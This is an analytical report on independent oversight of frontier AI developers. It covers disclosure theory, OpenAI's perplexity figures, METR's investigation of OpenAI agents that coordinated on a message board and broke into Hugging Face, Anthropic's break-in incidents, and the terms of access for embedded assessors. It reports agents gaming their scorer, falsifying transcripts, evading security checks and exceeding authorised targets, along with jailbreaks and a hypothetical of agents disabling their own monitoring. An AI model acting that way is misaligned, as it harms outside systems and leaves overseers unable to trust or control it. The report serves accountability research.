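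The best evidence that scoring changes what companies do comes from the 2024 round of the transparency index. Stanford CRFM asked developers to submit reports about their own models, and on average they disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators. Scores later fell, which suggests that the gain did not last, but the indicators also changed, so this is hard to tell. A developer can also disclose more about a model without making it safer.

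Critics of scorecards object that companies can earn points for documents rather than conduct. If a checklist awards a point for publishing risk tiers for loss of control, OpenAI gets that point whether or not it ever assigned a tier to Astra. Expert graders can mark a company down for bad conduct they know about, but much of what they know comes from the company. Scorecard makers could partly meet the objection by checking whether each developer kept the promises it made a year earlier, which would require going through them one by one, as the Midas Project did.

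### When silence is informative

A developer that leaves out a test result may have something to hide, and economists have worked out when it is sound to infer this. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, studied sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. The same reasoning applies to a developer with safety test results.

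Suppose that results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 1 the safest, and that everyone knows the developer has run the test. The developer can withhold the result but cannot fake it, and wants outsiders to think as well of the model as possible. If outsiders assumed that a silent developer had an average result, 0.5, every developer with a better result would publish. The silent ones would then all have results below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only a developer with the worst possible result has no reason to publish. Outsiders can therefore take silence as a sign that the result was very bad.

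The argument fails if outsiders don't know whether the developer ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that bad results can then stay hidden, because a developer with a bad result looks the same as one with no result. Let q be the probability that no test exists, and assume that a developer without a test cannot prove that it has none. Developers with results below some threshold t stay silent. When outsiders see silence, their best estimate of the model's safety is

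estimate = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q) × t]

The first term in the top bracket stands for developers with no test, whose models are average as far as anyone knows. The second stands for developers hiding results between 0 and t, which average t/2. The bottom bracket is the total probability of silence. A developer whose result is exactly t gains nothing either way, so the estimate must equal t. Solving for t gives

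t = √q / (1 + √q)

If there is an even chance that no test exists (q = 0.5), all results below 0.41 stay hidden. If the chance is one in ten, results below 0.24 stay hidden. As q approaches zero, so does the threshold, and the conclusion is the same as Grossman's and Milgrom's.

The formula also shows how suspicious outsiders should be of a developer that stays silent. The total probability of silence is √q, so a share 1 − √q of silent developers are hiding a result. As q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the share of developers that stay silent falls from 71% to 32%, but the share of silent developers that are hiding a result rises from 29% to 68%. Outsiders should therefore suspect a silent developer much more when they are fairly sure that a test took place.

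Proof that a test took place is valuable even when the result stays secret. OpenAI may have assessed the risk of losing control of Astra and withheld the result, or it may never have made the assessment its framework describes. Outsiders should worry about the model in the first case and about the company's procedures in the second, but they can't tell which is true. If an assessor confirmed that OpenAI had run a named test on a named version of Astra on a certain date, outsiders would know that a result existed, and OpenAI would have a reason to publish any result better than the worst. Competitors and attackers would learn almost nothing from the confirmation.

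A developer with a bad result won't volunteer this proof, so a law or an agreement has to require it before anyone knows how the test came out. The requirement also has to cover every run of the test, because otherwise the developer could run the test five times and obtain proof only of the best run.

Silence can also be innocent for another reason: publishing is a burden. Suppose everyone knows the test took place, but publishing the result is as bad for the developer as a drop of c in outsiders' estimate. A developer whose result t is right at the threshold for publishing gets t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it stays silent. These are equal when t = 2c, so the developer withholds results below 2c. If c is 0.1, it withholds results below 0.2.

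### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI published some figures on 22 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the data gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

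log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI measures it on its base models, after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 assigned a typical correct token a probability of about 37%, and a model that scored 0.76 assigned it about 47%. Pachocki writes that OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics once it moved to a model that scored about 0.76. He expects more major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

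Outsiders can use the figures to follow OpenAI's progress, including on unreleased models. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply, and that OpenAI's next internal model is ahead of GPT-6.2. Outsiders rarely get a number for an unreleased model. Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. That breakdown is his own judgement and is not measured in the graph.

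Outsiders cannot recompute any of the scores, because OpenAI measured them on its own private code, using base models the public cannot access. They cannot check, for instance, whether newer models do better partly because those models trained on more code like OpenAI's. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

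Changing the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also distort comparisons between models' scores. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a file into 300 tokens and a model averages 0.91 per token, for a total of 273. If another tokenizer cuts the same file into 280 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well averages 0.975 and looks worse. Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the file would solve this problem, because the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer.

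Microsoft has come closest to an outside check. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same private code and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the two scores are directly comparable. The result confirms that the test exists and that another company's model gets a plausible score on it, but Microsoft did not run OpenAI's models, so it does not confirm OpenAI's scores.

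Even accurate scores would leave out much of what outsiders want to know. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor their models better. He has not proposed a first limit or a date, so outsiders have no promise to check yet.

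Several commentators want Anthropic to publish its own scores. Developers routinely track these scores while training a model, so Anthropic almost certainly has them, and Dye's explanation for silence does not apply. Anthropic may be silent because publishing would cause it problems. thezvi points out that the company recently sold shares to the public and is in a legally sensitive "quiet period" until 14 December. Investors could also ask why such important scores were not in its share prospectus. Until that date, Anthropic's silence is only weak evidence that the scores are alarming.

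## Investigating an incident with the developer's own records

Finding out what an unreleased model did requires reading the developer's own records. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside assessors read its records after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, presents their findings and gives an unusually full account of how they worked and what they could not check.

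### The break-in

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. Perhaps 30–40% of the targets cannot be attacked that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across one another through an internal system for downloading software. About 1,200 agents eventually shared a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause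 investigations*.

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents on its systems, but its logs could not show why the agents took them. In July, OpenAI said the agents were trying to steal solutions to the benchmark. The transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, pointed to a different main motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Most were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and about 60 seemed to be interested mainly in the scorer. These counts are rough because an AI model sorted the transcripts and the assessors had no time to check its work carefully.

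### What OpenAI agreed to

METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. The agreement set seven questions for the assessors: which models took part and how OpenAI was using them, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the benchmark question. The other six closely resemble questions in METR's proposal.

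OpenAI also set the period under investigation, which ran from 26 June, when it says a model first gained administrator access to the internal download system, to 13 July, the day of the last serious attack on Hugging Face. The assessors could confirm the end date, because the transcripts showed the agents losing access that day and Hugging Face reported the same. Looking for an earlier case was out of scope, so they could not confirm the start date. Almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

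According to The Indian Express, the assessors could study the logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices. The company planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data and question staff, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

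OpenAI agreed from the start that the assessors could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the report. For example, it cut details of how it had trained the main model and allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the assessors' private report to the company had more than 100. Where OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording that told readers so. The assessors state on the first page that, apart from the places marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but they know where most of the gaps are. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

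Under the agreement, the assessors did not investigate:

- the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using in training since May
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July
- whether the agents attacked other targets that had nothing to do with Hugging Face
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
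- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach went
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI dealt with some of these matters in its own 38-page technical report, published the same day. According to the Indian Express, the report covers the whole two months of the incident, but in less depth than METR covered its single week. OpenAI called the episode the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" and set out how it would strengthen its security and incident response. It drew partly on the assessors' work, but the assessors did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was also outside their scope.

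### How the evidence changed

On the first visit, which began on the evening of 29 July, OpenAI gave the assessors about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million board entries, most of which were fragments of files. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the assessors wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing.

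They later learned that OpenAI had chosen the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents used. Such a search tends to find the agents that acted most conspicuously, and it can easily miss an agent that spent its time organising others.

On 3 August, the assessors proposed a much wider collection of data. They offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option, saying that gathering the rest would take a lot more time. During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the assessors measured the gap. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They then searched the transcripts for whoever had written those 15 messages and found three of the writers.

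Three out of 15 is 20%, but with so few messages the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 48% at 95% confidence. OpenAI searched for the same 15 authors more thoroughly and found six, which is consistent with a true share of 16% to 68%. In a larger sample of roughly 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, it traced 25% to a transcript in the set, which narrows the range to 20% to 30%. OpenAI put the true figure at roughly 30% after allowing for authors its search had missed, so the assessors had been trying to explain the attack from less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves some credit for producing the best evidence against its own selection, sharing it on 12 August and inviting the assessors back.

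For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found by searching the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the name of the message board. Of the transcripts supplied, 1,074 came from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly released. Some were also in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300. An outsider can judge this search much more easily than the earlier one, because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's opinion of which agents mattered.

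The new transcripts changed the findings substantially. After the second visit, the assessors knew what kinds of message the agents sent and understood more about how they reasoned about ethics, but METR says the assessors were still "very unsure how sophisticated this coordination was". Once they could see which agents had written and read each message, they could reconstruct large joint projects and put events in order. They found, for instance, that one agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often delegated further. The assessors had earlier thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in some project, but it usually referred to this agent. They also discovered that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team made some of its biggest findings, including the agents' complex organisation, only on its last day in the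 offices.

If the investigation had ended after the two days OpenAI first planned, the assessors could have published little more than a description of the message board and a list of doubts.

### Checking one record against another

The assessors still needed to know how complete the new set of transcripts was. The message board held what the agents posted, and the transcripts held what each agent did. If OpenAI had left out an agent's transcript, that agent's messages would still be on the board, but no transcript would show who posted them. So the assessors drew another 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI agent search all the transcripts for the action that produced each one.

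The search found the exact action for 93 of the messages. It found the agent but not the action for six more, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a restart of the agent's workspace had wiped part of it. It found no author for the remaining message. METR concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

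METR gives no margin of error for either figure. If 99 of 100 messages lead to an agent in the set, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 94.6% to just under 100%. (If the true share were 94.6%, only about one sample of 100 in every 40 would contain at most one untraceable message.) For the 93 messages traced to an exact action, the interval is about 86% to 97%. The sample alone therefore isn't quite enough to establish "well over 95%", but it makes a large gap very unlikely, and the difference from the 30% of early August is far too large to be due to chance. METR also used a different method to estimate that restarts had wiped 3–4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the lower of its two figures.

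The check samples posts from the main board, so it would miss any agent that never posted there. Agents also communicated elsewhere, for instance by sharing files on an outside service. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the internal download system. METR found this estimate plausible but did not look into it carefully.

Both records also came from OpenAI. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that stored the board, so they could have deleted messages before the company copied it on 20 July. The assessors saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and they think it unlikely that the copy was materially altered. The check would probably have revealed a transcript left out by accident, but it could not have detected an agent that someone had deliberately removed from both records.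 Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this.

The assessors tested their timeline in a similar way. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the assessors estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the time. To check these estimates, they asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Their estimates for those actions were accurate to within a few minutes, though METR warns that some of the others could be off by hours where an agent rarely saw the time. This kind of check takes a developer little effort, since the assessors needed only 20 answers to test a method they applied to every transcript.

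### What better data did not solve

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model, which OpenAI says it never intended to release. The assessors could not run this model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a reasonable precaution for a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that the assessors could only read records of what the model had done. They could not test whether it would do the same again in a similar situation.

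AI agents did most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and the assessors had only six days. Cotra said three people worked until ten at night, but even then they could have read only a small fraction of the transcripts. The assessors used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and write summaries, then read the passages it picked out and some chosen at random. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The assessors caught one agent leaving out a large part of the data behind a draft chart, and another inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They expect that there are other errors they haven't caught.

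GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, but the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the assessors had a second AI agent review the episode, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Greenblatt jokingly called the whole effort a "slop-vestigation", and Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

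A more awkward problem with using GPT-5.6 Sol is that it had taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The assessors did not notice it lying to them, but they are not confident they would have. Some of their findings therefore deserve more trust than others. They can show that agents knew the attack was out of bounds by quoting an agent's reasoning that its user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". But their finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people depends on GPT-5.6 Sol having searched properly for examples.

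The assessors also ran out of time to use all the evidence they had. They ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour. METR says that they could not read and incorporate much of the final analysis from three of these searches, which covered large joint projects, team structures and attempts to evade security checks. OpenAI may therefore have more evidence about these matters in files that the assessors can no longer open.

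Most of the transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, and an unknown number end too early. OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing from them, and the assessors saw no sign of redaction. This is evidence against tampering by the company, but it doesn't rule out further false entries by the agents. The assessors say they might have missed a subtle one.

### The argument over OpenAI's terms

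The Indian Express wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation, and quoted two critics of the result. One was Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was one of the assessors. Shlegeris said the investigation covered a small part of what had happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.

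The other was Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. She argues that commercial secrecy does not justify restricting access, because outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the companies that make them also care about their intellectual property.

The assessors reply that OpenAI was very forthcoming. It answered their questions, gave them more than a thousand transcripts, and raised their rate limit on its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They stand by their conclusions on the seven questions. But they acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with developers, and that they knew their report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this affected "judgment calls" they made during drafting,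 editing and redaction.

The footnote makes the report more credible because the authors honestly disclose that they made concessions, but less credible because readers don't know which ones. The report still contains plenty that OpenAI must have disliked publishing, so the concessions probably concerned tone and emphasis more than substance.

The reply addresses whether the findings are accurate, but Shlegeris objects mainly to the choice of questions. A report can accurately describe everything that agents did in one week of July without explaining why OpenAI took so long to notice or whether its new safeguards would prevent a repeat. Readers still depend on OpenAI's own report for that information. OpenAI said that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

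### What METR had asked for

METR's July proposal was much more ambitious. As The Decoder describes it, METR wanted developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would establish what had happened and look for the cause, asking, for example, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would work.

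| | METR's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days in OpenAI's offices |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts, or the test environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300, nearly all from one week |
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
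| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training | Search the training data for similar incidents; ideally, remove parts of it and see what changes | Out of scope |

METR had suggested that narrower investigations could get basic facts to the public sooner, and the OpenAI investigation makes sense as one of these. It took four weeks from the agreement to publication, and the public learned much more from it than from OpenAI's first statements. But the proposal also had a second stage, in which outsiders would trace the behaviour to its causes, and the agreement with OpenAI did not provide for that stage.

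### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic offered METR broader terms. It had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that METR would get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that Anthropic employees would be allowed to share confidential information with it. The agreement would initially last eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it.

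*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts for the company in July but missed a set of relevant ones. Staff found these in August while assembling transcripts for METR's inquiry. One of them recorded a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed in January, so Anthropic had held the record for months without knowing what was in it.

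The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic was relying on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, much as the assessors at OpenAI had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol.

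According to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, Anthropic's own explanation is that Claude discounted evidence that it was on the live internet and was willing to take potentially harmful actions to complete its task. METR can test this explanation by comparing the incidents with transcripts from other periods to see whether Claude reasons the same way when nothing goes wrong.

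METR does not seem to have published its findings on Anthropic's incidents yet. Its list of updates had no such report in late November, about eleven weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement. That is weak evidence, because the list also lacks the August report on Hugging Face. On 5 November, METR did publish an investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is separate from the inquiry into the break-ins.

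## Terms of access for outside assessors

METR and Redwood Research could read OpenAI's transcripts after the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI agreed to let them. Where no law gives an assessor a right of access, its agreement with the developer determines what it can see, whom it can question and how much it can publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised much broader agreements with embedded assessors, outsiders who work temporarily inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and people. The agreements that followed differ considerably.

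### What a developer could hide with each term

Suppose a developer's agents have twice tried to switch off their own monitoring during internal use, and the developer would rather nobody found out. If an assessor wants to know whether this has ever happened, the developer can use the ordinary terms of the access agreement to hide it, without forging any logs.

The developer could limit the scope to released models, or to months in which neither attempt took place. It could also make no claim about its monitoring at all. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. An assessor with that job would then have nothing to confirm about the developer's monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers may bring in assessors "at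 the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", so the developer would choose both the timing and the depth.

Within the agreed scope, the developer decides which systems and people to make available. Assessors who can see only the runs that a monitor flagged will miss an agent that switched the monitor off before it could flag anything. An engineer who noticed the gap might tell the assessors, but only if they are allowed to talk to him or her.

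Assessors on a short visit miss problems that take longer to find. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI at first thought attackers could not exploit either flaw. After further analysis, CAISI combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time.

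A developer that approves each member of the assessor's team can reject the person who best understands monitoring systems. If the developer also pays the assessor, it may not need to reject anyone, because an assessor that hopes for another contract has a reason to describe the two attempts gently even if the developer doesn't ask it to.

If the developer can redact the report, it could remove the two attempts, or just the details that show how serious they were. But a report without redactions can also leave out a lot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But the risk report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a survey of how staff used the models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was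 right to leave that evidence out.

A developer with a right to approve the whole text can change the wording or stop publication. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit METR's September summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 tests, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Readers know about these arrangements because METR disclosed them.

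Lastly, the developer could withdraw. If it can do so without the assessor telling anyone, the public won't know that an assessment ever began.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR accepted silent withdrawal when it worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic on its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls it the first systematic study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, led the work. They concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which a model pursues its own goals, such as getting more computing power.

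Some of the evidence came from a questionnaire that METR still uses. OpenAI updated its answers to the key claims before the June test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also placed a tester, David Rein, inside Anthropic. This is probably the exercise METR lists among its publications for March, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Rein's evidence is stronger than the questionnaire's because a tester can find weaknesses that the company doesn't know about.

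The option to leave silently probably made it easier to recruit four rivals for a pilot. It also means readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out when it saw where the questions were going. A company that stayed could have used the possibility of leaving as leverage in an argument over wording.

METR will need these companies again for any later edition, and the Hugging Face report gives some idea of how that dependence can affect a text. According to The Indian Express, METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Readers can't easily detect changes of emphasis, because every sentence can remain accurate even if the most worrying finding moves from the first page to the tenth.

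### Government testers and GPT-5.5

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign with both. The institutes have government funding and national security expertise that few private assessors can match, but they still rely on the developer to give them the right version of a model in time to test it.

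The UK institute could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI wanted to release the model to the public and rely on safeguards to keep most users from getting help with cyberattacks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testing it had arranged confirmed that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks it had verified.

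The institute's result therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI had since changed. The public had only OpenAI's account of the safeguards that customers got. Rerunning the old jailbreak on the launch version would have helped a little, but a failed attempt would have shown only that OpenAI had blocked one known attack. To learn how hard the new safeguards were to defeat, the institute would have had to search for a new jailbreak, probably for longer than six hours.

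An access agreement could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of days between the last change to the safeguards and the launch, with the final version available to the assessor throughout. This would delay developers, who would sometimes have to restart the waiting period after fixing problems the assessor found. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim accepts that the final safeguards may have been sound, and that OpenAI had other protections such as banning suspicious accounts. He objects that OpenAI alone could decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

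### The September pledges

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving a team of embedded assessors "ongoing, employee-like access". He wanted them to check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them with the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison makes the plan look somewhat stronger than it is, since a bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic could choose its own assessors.

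According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the terms in the essay would give assessors desks, badges, company computers and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. Assessors could speak directly to employees and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

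Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that his company would also adopt independent assessors with employee-level access, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

Assessors and researchers published their own minimum conditions in an open letter on 18 September. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed it at first, and the number later passed 200. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded assessor or have "other significant commercial business" with it. It also rules out any payment that depends on the findings. The signatories also wanted broad access, independent control of the findings and protection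 from retaliation.

At the end of the month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The Indian Express points out that it did not specify how to conduct the evaluations. A company could therefore comply with the accord through an agreement much narrower than the one Amodei had described.

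### The dispute over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what assessors could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that an assessor's staff would take what they had learned to a rival. They discussed having their own employees observe the embedded teams, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

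The fear is reasonable, because few people can do this work and several developers want them. But both precautions would make the assessments worse. An engineer is less likely to admit to a mistake when a colleague from another department is sitting in. And assessors who have worked at only one developer can't tell whether its practices are unusually weak.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that assessors it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new assessors' reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let assessors disclose whether it had made major redactions. However, a contract seen by Reuters barred an assessor from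 publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause comes close to a right of approval if the company defines "confidential" broadly enough.

The talks with Anthropic had progressed by 8 October, and the company announced its terms a week later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Assessors in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly dispute the redactions. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and much wider access.

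Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic has to agree the categories of permitted redactions in advance, so it can't add one after reading an unfavourable draft. The team also has to keep its work from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the risk of leaks without keeping all of METR away from other developers, but those colleagues cannot help check the team's reasoning.

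### What the companies agreed to

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people in charge of them. Transluce studies how AI systems behave and how to oversee them, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table sets out the main terms. It draws on Anthropic's announcements, as given by NDTV and in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and on the passages thezvi quotes from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements.

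| Developer and assessor | Subject | Access and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of internal risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | First-tier access for a narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
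| Anthropic and Faculty | Model tests, red-teaming, alignment and safeguards | Details still open in September; more limited than METR's in October | More limited rights than METR's |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
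| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential material and let assessors disclose major redactions |
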